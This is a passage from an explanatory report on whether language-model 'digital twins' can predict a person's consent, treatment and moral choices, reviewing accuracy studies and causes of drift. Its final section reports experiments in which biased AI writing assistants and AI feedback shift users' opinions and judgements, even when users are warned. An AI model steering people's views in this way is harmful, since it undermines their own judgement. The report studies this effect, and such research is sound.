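Near-duplicates therefore don't explain the result, but related questions remain, especially in the prompts with survey answers. For example, a model predicting whether a participant thinks sex before marriage is wrong could have her answer about sex between young teenagers in its prompt. When the researchers had Opus read 200 participants' records, it judged that their other survey and personality answers stated or implied about 55% of the answers it was looking for. The mega-study's questions had fewer related questions in the record, because researchers wrote many of them after the record was complete and chose them for unrelated projects.

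A base model's training data may also include descriptions of the tests it is given. Most of the experiments in Twin-2K-500 are famous, and papers and textbooks describe their usual results. Peng and colleagues found signs of this problem in a study of the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The models showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new version. A model that reproduces a textbook result may resemble people on average without having learned anything about the person it represents.

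Park and colleagues answer one of the mega-study's criticisms, Peng and colleagues' finding that their models' answers were closer to a generic model's than to the real person's. Park and colleagues found the same for models given only demographics, but models given interviews and survey answers matched the real person 73% of the time and a generic model 64% of the time. It is unknown whether this would hold on the mega-study's questions, since nobody has interviewed its participants in the same way.

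### When more information helps

Most of these records came from surveys or interviews that researchers designed for the purpose, but the biobank would more likely have whatever it had collected over the years. *Synthetic Personalities* tests a record of that kind, the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households about work, family, spending and other topics for 41 years. Its 2023 round alone contains more than 900 answers per person. The researchers built models of 500 participants and used them to predict 183 withheld answers.

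The researchers tested 60 combinations of three freely downloadable models, five amounts of personal information, two ways of presenting it and two reasoning settings. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the mega-study's average. Choosing the best of 60 combinations slightly inflates these figures, but the correlation is more likely high because the withheld questions came from the same panel as the personal information. A person's job, household and income are more closely related than their neuroticism and their opinion of hiring algorithms.

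More information helped in the German data, but each addition helped less than the one before. The researchers ranked the questions by how widely people's answers varied, since a question that everyone answers alike can't be used to tell people apart. Three-quarters of the ranked questions gave most of the benefit at a much lower cost than the whole set. All three models were more accurate when given the full record as questions and answers than when given a written portrait of the person. Letting the models reason before answering improved their ranking of people but not their accuracy.

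In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested how the amount and the relevance of information about a person affect predictions. They had several models predict people's answers to Big Five questionnaires from different parts of each person's record. The full record usually gave the best predictions, but a selection of answers closely related to the Big Five did nearly as well and occasionally better. Demographics alone did clearly worse. In a separate test, they repeated the Twin-2K-500 tasks with six models and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, almost the same as the original result. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

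Relevance also explains why the small model used by Deng and colleagues predicted purchases better from seven survey answers about spending and brands than from the full record. Three other models, including larger ones from OpenAI, were given the full record, and none reliably beat the small model with its seven answers. However, the best predictions were right only about 62% of the time, while participants repeated 85% of their own purchase decisions. Deng and colleagues claim only that their method carries over to new people and new products within the pricing task.

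People's ordinary writing seems to be a much poorer source. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as that person. They compared the results with random draws from the distribution of scores in the general population and with the models' default answers, neither of which used the posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and longer collections of posts did not reliably reduce the errors.

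Di Cursi and colleagues also split the results by people's actual scores, because a model can have a low average error without predicting individual differences at all. If eight of ten people score 3 on a trait, one scores 1 and one scores 5, a model that predicts 3 for everyone has an average error of 0.4 points and an accuracy of 0.90, but it can't identify the two unusual people. The real models behaved somewhat like this. They did best near the middle of the range. For people with very high or very low scores, they often predicted scores close to the middle, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other.

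To find the source of the difficulty, the researchers replaced the posts with the person's actual trait scores. GPT-4 then gave suitable answers fairly consistently, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So at least for GPT-4, the main problem seems to be inferring personality from posts, rather than answering a questionnaire in character. The models in this study are old, and current ones might interpret posts better.

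Even so, Park and colleagues' interviews did improve predictions of the same traits. An interviewer asked participants about their health, worries, relationships and hopes, whereas Facebook posts contain whatever people felt like sharing. According to Opus, the interview transcripts contained or implied the answers to 53% of the personality questions, and to 84% of those about neuroticism. The P4's designers hoped to predict patients' treatment choices from emails, blogs and social media as well as direct questions. These results suggest that the direct questions would be much more useful.

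### How far the tests reach

These tests differ in how close the withheld questions are to the record, on a scale from a reworded question to a question in a domain where another principle may take priority. The record tends to help more when the questions are closer to it.

| Test | Withheld questions | Distance from the record | Did the personal record help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Personalities* | Other questions from the German panel | Same domains | Yes, with diminishing returns |
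| Park and colleagues, survey | Attitudes and circumstances | Mostly domains that the record touches | Yes, by 9 to 12 points over demographics |
| Deng and colleagues | Purchases of new products | Same domain as the answers about spending | Seven relevant answers beat the full record |
| Toubia and colleagues | Classic experiments and purchases | Mostly new domains | Not compared with demographics |
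| Peng and colleagues | 164 outcomes on varied subjects | Mostly new domains | Ranking improved, accuracy hardly did |
| Park and colleagues, games | Sharing and investing real money | New domain | No gain in accuracy |

Di Cursi and colleagues' study doesn't fit on the scale, since Facebook posts aren't answers to questions at all.

The placements are rough. A single study can include both near and distant questions, and the tests also differ in their models, records and scoring, so distance may not be the only reason for the pattern. Park and colleagues' data provide a fairer comparison because the same people, interviews and model appear in both rows. Interviews added 9 points of accuracy on the survey. On the games, the average error was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 with demographics and 0.28 with interviews. Predicting the average choice for everyone would also give an error of 0.28.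 People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the first and second time they were asked.

The games come closer to morality than most survey questions do. In one, participants decide how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. Interviewing participants for two hours about their lives, families and values did not make the models more accurate at predicting this decision. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. That would matter more if a biobank wanted to know what Ruth would do rather than what she would say.

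No one designed these tests around principles, so we can't tell from the scores whether a model used a principle the person holds or only a statistical link between her answers. The nearest evidence for the joint cancer project comes from the German panel and the General Social Survey, where related answers helped models predict new ones. But those models had hundreds of answers or a long interview, and Ruth has given four answers. The nearest evidence for the promise to a dying parent comes from the mega-study and the games, where even a long record made little or no difference to accuracy.

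## Accuracy on moral and medical choices

When a patient can't speak for herself, a relative usually speaks for her. A personal model that is often wrong could still be the best guide available if it is wrong less often than the relative. Predicting treatment choices is therefore in one way an easier test than predicting survey answers. It is also closer to Ruth's case, because agreeing to treatment is a form of consent.

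### How often relatives are right

Researchers test how well relatives and other surrogates predict a person's treatment choices by describing imaginary medical situations to people who can answer, since a patient in a coma can't say whether her husband guessed correctly. In one situation, a major stroke has left the person in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine. The person says whether she would want treatments such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), an attempt to restart a stopped heart. Her surrogate separately predicts her answers.

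Shalowitz and colleagues describe a review of 16 studies that used this method. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 pairs of answers. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the surrogates were right 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 72%). They did better on scenarios about the patient's current health (79%) than on scenarios about dementia (58%), where they were little better than chance.

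*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports similar findings, with a median agreement of 71% and the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. In one 1997 study in that review, surrogates' accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking more would help families predict a patient's choices. The 16-study review found that one-time informal conversations didn't improve surrogates' predictions. But in the 1997 study, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher predicted better than those who hadn't. *I Wish I Knew*, which studied older couples in Switzerland, notes that earlier discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know". It concludes that neither formal nor informal planning for future care easily improves their predictions.

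Even the modest percentages in these reviews can overstate surrogates' skill, because many scenarios have one popular answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered an imaginary stroke. The surrogates agreed with the patients 76.5% of the time overall. The table compares their accuracy on each question with the accuracy of always giving the patients' most common answer.

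| Question to the patient | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Would you want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment? | 96% | 97.5% |
| Would you want a procedure to remove the clot rather than the drug? | 87% | 90.5% |
| Would you join a standard randomized trial rather than take the drug? | 74% | 78.5% |
| Would you join an adaptive trial rather than take the drug? | 49% | 58% |

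An adaptive trial changes its design as results come in, such as by giving more patients the treatment that seems to be working. On all four questions, always guessing the most popular answer would have been more accurate than relying on the surrogate. The researchers also calculated kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

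The last two questions matter most for a biobank because they are about consent to research. Of the 43 patients who would have joined the standard trial, surrogates identified only nine. Relatives' accuracy is therefore a weak standard for a model to beat, at least on research consent. A model should also be more accurate than guessing the most common answer, which a survey of other patients could supply.

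All these studies are limited because what people want when they imagine a stroke may not be what they would want after a real one. Earp and colleagues accept that this can't be fully solved. A patient who dies can't confirm the decision, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness and answer differently than she would have before it. They suggest also studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers could predict these people's choices from older data, ask them what they want while they can still answer, and ask again if they recover. Preferences also change without any dramatic event. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

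### Predicting the wish for resuscitation

Most work on preference predictors is still theoretical. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, published in March 2026, mentions only initial studies of their technical feasibility. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Jox and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test described here and the only one to compare a model with people's partners.

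Researchers used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. The survey asked people whether they would want to be resuscitated if their heart or breathing stopped. The researchers trained three statistical models to predict the answer. One used demographic facts, another used information that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and the third added richer information about the person's own preferences.

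The researchers divided the participants into five groups so that they never tested a model on people it had learned from. They trained each model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted better than the participants' partners did.

The model given only demographic facts also predicted a person's choices better than the person she lived with, even though it had no information about her values. This is good evidence for the original P3, which predicts from the choices of similar people. It is weaker evidence for the P4, although Earp and colleagues call the system "P4-like". The 70.6% is the best result for any of the models and doesn't show how much the personal information added. If the demographic model came close to that figure, the personal information added little.

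*Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* reports that most older adults in a Swiss survey wanted CPR, so predicting "yes" for everyone would be right more than half the time. A model's accuracy on this question should be compared with that rate, not with 50%. The survey may have missed people in very poor health or in nursing homes, whose families are especially likely to need a prediction.

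A correct prediction may also reproduce a mistake. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences to Be Resuscitated* describes a survey that asked some participants how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after CPR outside a hospital. Those who overestimated the chance were more likely to want CPR themselves. A woman who says yes to CPR because she thinks it usually works might say no once a doctor tells her the odds. A model trained on the survey would match her current answer but not the one she would give after learning the odds.

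Starke and Jox had earlier called it "overly optimistic" to expect a P4 to overcome its technical problems soon, but as Earp and colleagues point out, they then built the first prototype. Earp and colleagues also describe Park and colleagues' interview-based models as about 85% accurate, and take this as a sign that predictions in medicine could improve. But that figure is normalized accuracy, and always guessing the most common answer would score about 75% on the same measure, so it can't be compared with the 68% for surrogates.

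### Training a model on treatment scenarios

The Swiss survey recorded one yes-or-no wish about CPR. Other researchers have collected several treatment decisions from each person and asked a language model to predict the next one.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, built a prototype with OpenAI's GPT-4o for people planning their future care. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, first entered their preferences and then decided whether they would want CPR in five situations:

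1. They have a sudden but treatable illness, such as an infection.
2. Their cancer has become incurable, but they feel fairly well and have one or two years to live.
3. Chemotherapy has left them bedbound and dependent on others.
4. They have moved to a nursing home, and the cost and work of caring for them are a worry.
5. They have weeks to live and are barely conscious, and their relatives disagree about CPR.

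The prototype applied a participant's earlier answers to later situations. Participants agreed with it 86.7% of the time, or in about 65 of 75 decisions. NUS Medicine cites this figure as an early result for its P4 project.

The figure is much higher than 68%, but it comes from a different kind of test. The situations run from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and many people would accept CPR in the first and refuse it in the last. GPT-4o might have matched a good share of the answers with no personal information. Sim and colleagues wanted to learn what role people would give such a system, and didn't set out to measure this. Participants also trained the prototype and judged it in the same workshop, and it is easier to get people to agree with a suggestion than to predict their answers in advance. The most useful finding may be that six of the 15 participants couldn't name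 anyone they trusted to decide for them, which suggests there is demand for such a system.

### How many examples a model needs

Ruth has given four answers, so it matters how quickly a model learns from each one. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with different numbers of examples. Each question offered two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations, and cost to the patient.

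The 50 "patients" were synthetic, with answers generated by computer from those of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. When the researchers chose the 28 examples at random for each patient, accuracy was 69.9%. With five examples it was 53%, barely better than chance. It rose to 64% with ten and then levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously.

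*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, explains that the synthetic cancer patients in the first experiment all had similar preferences. That experiment therefore showed that GPT-4 could learn a shared pattern from examples, but not that it could learn how one patient's preferences differ from another's.

The follow-up used 605 patients, again synthetic, whose preferences did differ. Each chose six times between two donor kidneys that differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 had to predict one of each patient's choices from some of the other five.

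| Examples from the patient | Correct predictions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 72.0–78.8% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 74.7–81.3% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 76.7–83.0% |

With five examples, GPT-4 scored 80% on questions about kidneys and 53% on questions about cancer treatments. The number of examples was the same, so the difference must come from the questions. GPT-4 answered the kidney questions correctly three times in four after a single example, which suggests that many of them had an obvious answer, such as a kidney that works for longer. Four more examples added 4.5 points. The researchers don't report a score with no examples, so it is unknown how much the first example helped.

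Synthetic patients are probably easier to predict than real ones. The researchers generated them from a statistical model that gives each patient a set of weights and adds some randomness, much like the model of self-driving car dilemmas. Real people don't always decide by fixed weights, as the interviews by Keswani and colleagues showed. The researchers also adjusted their prompt because GPT-4 at first sometimes predicted the answer to the wrong question. A newer language model might do better than GPT-4, but neither experiment tested one.

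### Predicting who should get a kidney

In the treatment studies, people chose treatments for themselves. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used the more clearly moral question of whom a hospital should save. Its data came from 132 people who each made 40 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependants and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Each participant saw a different set of pairs.

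The researchers showed eight language models 20 of a person's choices and told them to predict the other 20 as if they were that person. They also asked for predictions without any examples. For comparison, they fitted two simple programs, a decision tree and a small neural network, to the same 20 choices, separately for each person. The decision tree reaches an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients.

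| Predictor | No examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight language models | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest gain | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, the largest loss | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 76.6% |
| Neural network fitted to the person | – | 82.4% |

Giving the language models 20 directly relevant examples did not change their average accuracy. The small network, which had never seen any text about kidneys or ethics, was 24 percentage points more accurate than the language models. Its score may have been close to the best possible, given how often people in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study changed their answer when shown the same pair again.

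Twenty choices contain enough information to predict the next 20 quite well, so the failure doesn't lie in the record. In a second experiment, which helps to locate the failure, Dickerson and colleagues pooled 30 choices from each of the 132 people, fine-tuned four smaller language models on them, and tested the models on each person's remaining ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7% accuracy.

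The training examples described the two patients but not the person choosing, so the fine-tuned model couldn't have learned anything about individuals. It learned what people in this group usually choose, and from that alone it predicted about 77% of choices correctly. The neural network fitted to each person did roughly 6 percentage points better, though the comparison is only approximate because the two tests used different numbers of choices.

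The ordinary language models' default answers were therefore a poor match for what most participants would choose, and the 20 examples didn't correct them. Similar mismatches appeared in another set of comparisons from the same research. People gave more importance to a patient's age than to their drinking, while many language models did the reverse. When patients differed only in their number of dependants, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the one with fewer, unlike most people.

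The reason the examples didn't help is less clear. The language models may have kept to their defaults despite the examples, or they may have generalized wrongly from them. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by more than 5 points, which suggests that some models generalized wrongly, since ignoring the examples would have left its accuracy unchanged.

These language models are all well behind the current ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained most, was among the strongest in the test, so newer models might do better. But a model that uses one kind of record well may not use another well. In Park and colleagues' study, GPT-4o predicted survey answers better from long interviews than from demographics, yet in the kidney test its accuracy fell from 60.5% to 57.2% when it received the examples. A developer therefore can't assume that a language model is using a person's answers just because they are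 in the prompt, but can check by removing them and seeing whether accuracy falls.

In another version of the experiment, participants could also choose to flip a coin. The language models averaged 46.5% accuracy without examples and 47.8% with them, while the small network reached 76.1%. Fine-tuning made the language models choose the coin more often, but mostly in cases where the person had not. They missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had been undecided. A personal model trained this way could give a firm answer to the questions its owner finds hardest.

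Judging by the experiment, a small network is the better tool for Ruth when a question resembles the ones she has answered, provided she has answered about 20 of them. But like other statistical models, it can't process the question about a promise. A language model can, but the ones tested couldn't learn a person's views on a much easier question.

### The untested distances

Almost all this evidence concerns new cases in the same domain. The kidney experiment predicted choices about kidneys from other choices about kidneys, Cheng and colleagues predicted treatment choices from similar ones, and the prototype in Singapore predicted one CPR decision from another. These tests are about as far from the record as the joint cancer project is in Ruth's case.

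Only the Swiss study went further, using a personalized model to predict a decision about CPR from other information about people's preferences. It is unclear how much that information helped. None of the studies tested whether a principle that a person had shown in one domain applied in another, as the question about voice recordings would. They also didn't test any question on which a different principle might take priority, as with the promise.

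Almost none of the tests start from a person's consent answers. The stroke study asked surrogates to predict consent to research, but they relied on what they knew of the patient and had no record of earlier consent decisions. The closest is the calculation from De Vries and colleagues' survey, in which people's own willingness to give blanket consent helped somewhat to predict their opinion of it as a policy, but both questions were about biobanks. No test yet appears to use consent answers alone to predict answers to unrelated moral questions.

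Researchers could run such a study without much difficulty by asking a few hundred people for 20 or 30 consent decisions, then for their views on promises, lying, loyalty and other subjects unrelated to samples or data. A model would predict each person's views three times, with that person's consent answers in its prompt, with a stranger's, and with none. If a person's own answers gave no better predictions than a stranger's, they would contain nothing about that person's wider morality that the model could use. Asking the moral questions again a few weeks later would show how stable people's answers are, which limits how accurately any model could predict them.

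## How a model drifts from the person

Drift is a systematic or growing gap between a model's answers and what the person believes. Unlike random errors, it doesn't cancel out across many models. If a biobank runs models of 1,000 donors and their errors are random, wrongly predicting "yes" about as often as "no", its estimate of how many donors are willing will still be roughly right, even though it has misjudged many individuals. Drift has four main sources. General training can pull the model's answers toward a default, the model can apply a person's principles more strictly than she does, the person or the base model can change, and the person can adopt the model's mistakes as her own views.

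### The pull of general training

If Ruth's record doesn't shift the base model's default answers enough, her model will give much the same answers as anyone else's. In a mega-study, Peng and colleagues compared people's answers on 164 outcomes with those of their digital twins. They describe five distortions in the twins and think several come from the base model.

On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers differed less from one another than people's answers did. Peng and colleagues also put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far apart different sets of answers were.

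| Twins with the full record compared with | Average distance |
|---|---|
| The same model given only demographics | 0.132 |
| The same model given no personal information | 0.175 |
| The real people | 0.252 |

Even after being given a person's answers to more than 500 questions, a digital twin answered more like a model with no information about the person than like the person.

The comparison makes the twins look slightly worse than they are, because people answer inconsistently. That inconsistency adds to the distance between a model and a person but not to the distance between two models. In Toubia and colleagues' earlier test, people's second answers were about 0.18 away from their first. That test used different questions, but no model could have closed the whole gap of 0.252. Some of the low variation in the twins' answers may also be ordinary shrinkage, which reduces overall error.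 Peng and colleagues propose measuring progress by comparing the spread of twins' answers with the spread of people's. The distances are a better test, because a model could match people's spread by adding random noise, which wouldn't bring its answers closer to the person's.

The twins' answers were closest to those of models given only 14 demographic facts, at a distance of 0.132, the smallest in the table. This suggests stereotyping: a twin of Ruth might answer much like a typical woman of her age, education and politics. The twins did make some use of the full record, since it helped them rank people. But the records also limited accuracy. Peng and colleagues gave the same records to a standard statistical program and trained it on other participants' answers to each question. Even with 650 participants to learn from, its correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29, so removing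 the base model's influence would probably not have made the twins accurate.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits. A biobank could look for such differences by comparing accuracy between demographic groups, but these may be the wrong groups to compare. In the Dutch panel, Jia and colleagues found no large differences by gender, age or type of household, but their models were clearly less accurate for people with unusual patterns of answers. If Ruth has an ordinary background and unusual opinions, a demographic check would not reveal that her model is poor.

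The ideological bias matters most for consent. The twins' answers were more trusting of others, more favourable to taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more accepting of technology, including hiring by algorithm, than those of the people they represented. The twins also rated online targeting as less of an intrusion on their privacy. People who find a use of their data less intrusive are presumably more willing to allow it, so a model with this bias would tend to predict "yes" for people who would say "no", and would make the same mistake for many donors at once. The finding is about advertising, and the bias could be weaker or stronger for blood samples. The biobank could find out by asking some donors directly and counting the model's wrong yeses and wrong noes separately, since a single accuracy figure would not show which error was more common.

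The last distortion is excess rationality. The twins gave too many correct answers on factual questions and avoided common mistakes in reasoning. Zhang and Ma found the same in other models. About 45% of people refused the imaginary vaccine, although it was less deadly than the flu it prevented, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins refused it in the five models for which they report a figure. Psychologists attribute such refusals to omission bias, a preference for harm from doing nothing over a smaller harm from acting. Refusing is a mistake if the only aim is to survive, but some people may see a moral difference between dying of an illness and dying of an injection they agreed to. A model that removes the supposed mistake also removes their reason for refusing. Peng and colleagues recommend testing for excess rationality with new problems, because a model can reproduce a famous human error that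 its training data describes.

The pull toward a default can also make models of different people resemble one another. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this persona collapse in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They invented 1,144 people, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics, occupation and hobbies, and had eight language models answer as each person. The tasks were a personality questionnaire, 131 moral scenarios rated from 1 to 5, and a short self-introduction.

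To measure collapse on a single question, they calculated how many of the answer options a model effectively used:

E = 1 / Σ p(c)²

Here p(c) is the share of personas that chose option c. If all of them choose the same option, E is 1, and if they use all five equally, E is 5. On the moral scenarios, E averaged 1.20 for Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights. A question would get about that score if 91% of personas gave one answer and 9% gave another. In 17 scenarios, all 1,144 personas gave the same rating.

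Xiao and colleagues also treated each set of personality answers as a point in space and compared the simulated points with those of 2,058 real people. They measured coverage (the share of regions containing real people that also contained a persona), uniformity (how evenly the personas spread out) and complexity (the number of independent ways they differed). No model matched people on all three. Adding more personas barely helped, and training a model to play characters made coverage worse, in one case lowering it from 0.47 to 0.16.

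That model, CoSER-Llama-8B, chose the middle option for 84% of its personality answers but had the widest range on the moral scenarios, with an average E of 4.27. Variety on one task is therefore a poor guide to variety on another. A high E doesn't show accuracy either, since random answers would score close to 5. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the moral scenarios, so they can't say how much variation would have been right. They also left out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their personas were lists of attributes, which give a model less information than a real person's answers.

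The simplest way to check whether a model's answers reflect a particular donor is to run it again without her record, and then with a stranger's. If the answers hardly change, they come mostly from the model's defaults.

### A principle without exceptions

A model can also go wrong by relying too heavily on something true about a person. Suppose Ruth holds the principle "no commercial users", and her model has inferred it correctly. A small company then asks for samples to develop a test for a rare muscle disease. The model predicts a refusal and cites the insurer and the cosmetics company in support. But Ruth's nephew has the disease, and no university is working on a test. She would agree to the request even if someone reminded her of her principle, because she never meant it to cover a case like this.

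A model that always gives the most likely answer will miss a person's exceptions, even if it knows how often they occur. Suppose Ruth would refuse 16 out of 20 commercial requests, and nothing in her record indicates which four she would accept. The most likely answer is "no" each time, so the model predicts 20 refusals. It is right 80% of the time, but it makes Ruth seem more rigid than she is.

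Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 language models with real respondents on 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. A single underlying dimension explained a substantially larger share of the variation in the personas' answers than in the respondents' answers. That share is one measure of what Converse called constraint. The personas also lacked some of the weaker patterns that link people's opinions in other ways.

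Part of this difference would appear even if the models captured people's views perfectly, because careless answers make those views look less connected than they are. But people also hold firm views on single issues, as Lauderdale and colleagues found, and a model that derives each opinion from one general outlook will miss these.

Barrie and Cerina described their personas by demographic traits. A longer record might loosen the links, but it did not fully do so in Zhang and Ma's study, which tested several amounts of personal information, up to a person's full record. At every amount, the models failed to reproduce how strongly individual questions are linked to personality traits, and the links were often stronger in the models than in people.

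Xiao and colleagues found an extreme form of drift when they labelled personas high or low on a trait such as extraversion. Models that followed the labels closely turned the personas into caricatures. In Qwen3-32B, the average gap between "high" and "low" personas was 13.7 standard deviations, whereas psychologists consider a gap of 2 between groups of people huge. The extraverted personas apparently almost never wanted to stay at home, as extraverted people sometimes do.

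A developer has to look for exceptions to detect over-consistency. Ruth could answer a set of requests that all involve one principle, including hard ones like the test for her nephew's disease, and the developer could compare the number of exceptions she makes with the number the model predicts. Having the model output probabilities might also help. If it gave each of the 20 commercial requests an 80% chance of refusal, it would correctly predict that Ruth would accept about four.

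Those probabilities would need testing too. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) examined 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of text. It gave the models 11 facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees and compared the probabilities with the employees' real answers to 68 questions about work. All 14 models predicted the answers less well than a method that ignored the individual and used only the share of other respondents who chose each option. The 11 facts were of little use for prediction, since even a statistical model trained on them beat those shares by only 1%.

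### When the person or the base model changes

Ruth's four answers record what she thought when she enrolled. If she has since changed her mind about companies, a model that reproduces those answers perfectly will be wrong about her current views, and nothing in the record will show the change.

It is unclear how quickly a record goes out of date. Jia and colleagues' models, which used survey answers from before 2023, matched the overall pattern of later answers best on family, politics, values and religion, and worst on personality, leisure and social life. The researchers suggest that political and religious views are easier to predict partly because they are stable. But family circumstances are also easy to guess from background facts. The study did not compare old records with fresh ones, so it can't separate the effect of a record's age from the difficulty of the subject.

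A developer might try to keep a model current by telling it about later events. Zhang and Ma tried this with data from the COVID-19 pandemic, adding the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events to the prompt. The models usually recognised the period, but their predictions barely improved. The accuracy of one model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% whatever information was added. Telling a model about changes in the world is apparently not enough for it to work out how a particular person has changed.

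Predicting a change of mind is hard even when the cause is known. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people in the UK gave their views on three topics, read Reddit comments about them and gave their views again. Six language models then simulated each person from demographic and personality data. When the researchers supplied the person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no overall bias in either direction but still made errors about individuals. When the models generated the starting view themselves, all six produced too many neutral positions, and their simulated people changed their minds more often than real people but by smaller amounts. The demographic and personality data didn't consistently help.

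*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also found that models' beliefs changed differently from people's. It suggests that models may not reproduce processes such as motivated reasoning well, in which people reach the conclusion they want to be true. For Ruth, a recent real answer is therefore much more useful than a simulation of how an old one might have changed.

The biobank can detect change by asking donors some of the old questions again, but a different answer doesn't prove a new opinion, because people answer some questions differently even after a week or two. If donors repeat 80% of their answers after two weeks and 65% after six years, the drop of 15 percentage points is a rough measure of lasting change. The biobank could calculate this drop separately for each topic to find out which parts of its records are going out of date fastest.

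The model can also change while Ruth stays the same. Companies regularly replace base models, and the new one may produce different answers from the same record. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 released between June 2023 and January 2024. Each version had to answer as a man or as a woman and rate how much various claims could harm particular groups. On claims about abortion, the average gap between the simulated men and women fell from 2.09 points in the first version to 1.09 in the second, then rose to 1.27 in the third. Even ratings of harmless statements such as "A circle is round" shifted slightly.

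GPT-3.5 is very old, but newer models have the same problem. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines on their employee survey, scoring how closely each model's answers as a whole resembled those of the real employees, including the links between questions. The newest release did worse than an earlier one in five lines by more than chance would explain, and it did not do better by that margin in any line. With Park and colleagues' interviews, however, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 made predictions about individuals more accurate. An upgrade may therefore make a model better for one use and worse for another.

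A new model can be more accurate on average and still change a person's answers, some of them for the worse. Suppose the old model of Ruth is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the new one on 74. The two might disagree on as few as four questions if they make mostly the same mistakes, or on 56 if they make entirely different ones. In the second case, the new model is wrong on 26 questions that the old one got right. Neumann and colleagues recommend that the developer give both models the same record and questions before switching, to see which predictions have changed. This takes little effort and needs no new answers from Ruth, but someone still has to ask her which predictions are correct.

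### When the person adopts the model's answer

The person and the model can also influence each other. If Ruth accepts a wrong prediction and gives it as her answer, the system may store it as evidence of what she thinks. Future predictions will then rely partly on the model's own mistake.

Several experiments show that AI suggestions can change people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

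*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar result from two further experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments for the same position, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. So a label reading "this is only a prediction" might not protect Ruth.

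*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, based on interviews with 19 users of a writing assistant and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. People often read a suggestion before they had finished forming their own idea, then developed the suggestion instead. They felt fully in control because they could edit or delete anything. Ruth would be in a similar position if her model answered a question she had never thought about. She could reject the answer, but she would have no view of her own to compare it with.

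People also change answers they have already given. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Brief glimpses of faces are easier to doubt than moral convictions, so the 33% figure may not apply to Ruth's views on companies.

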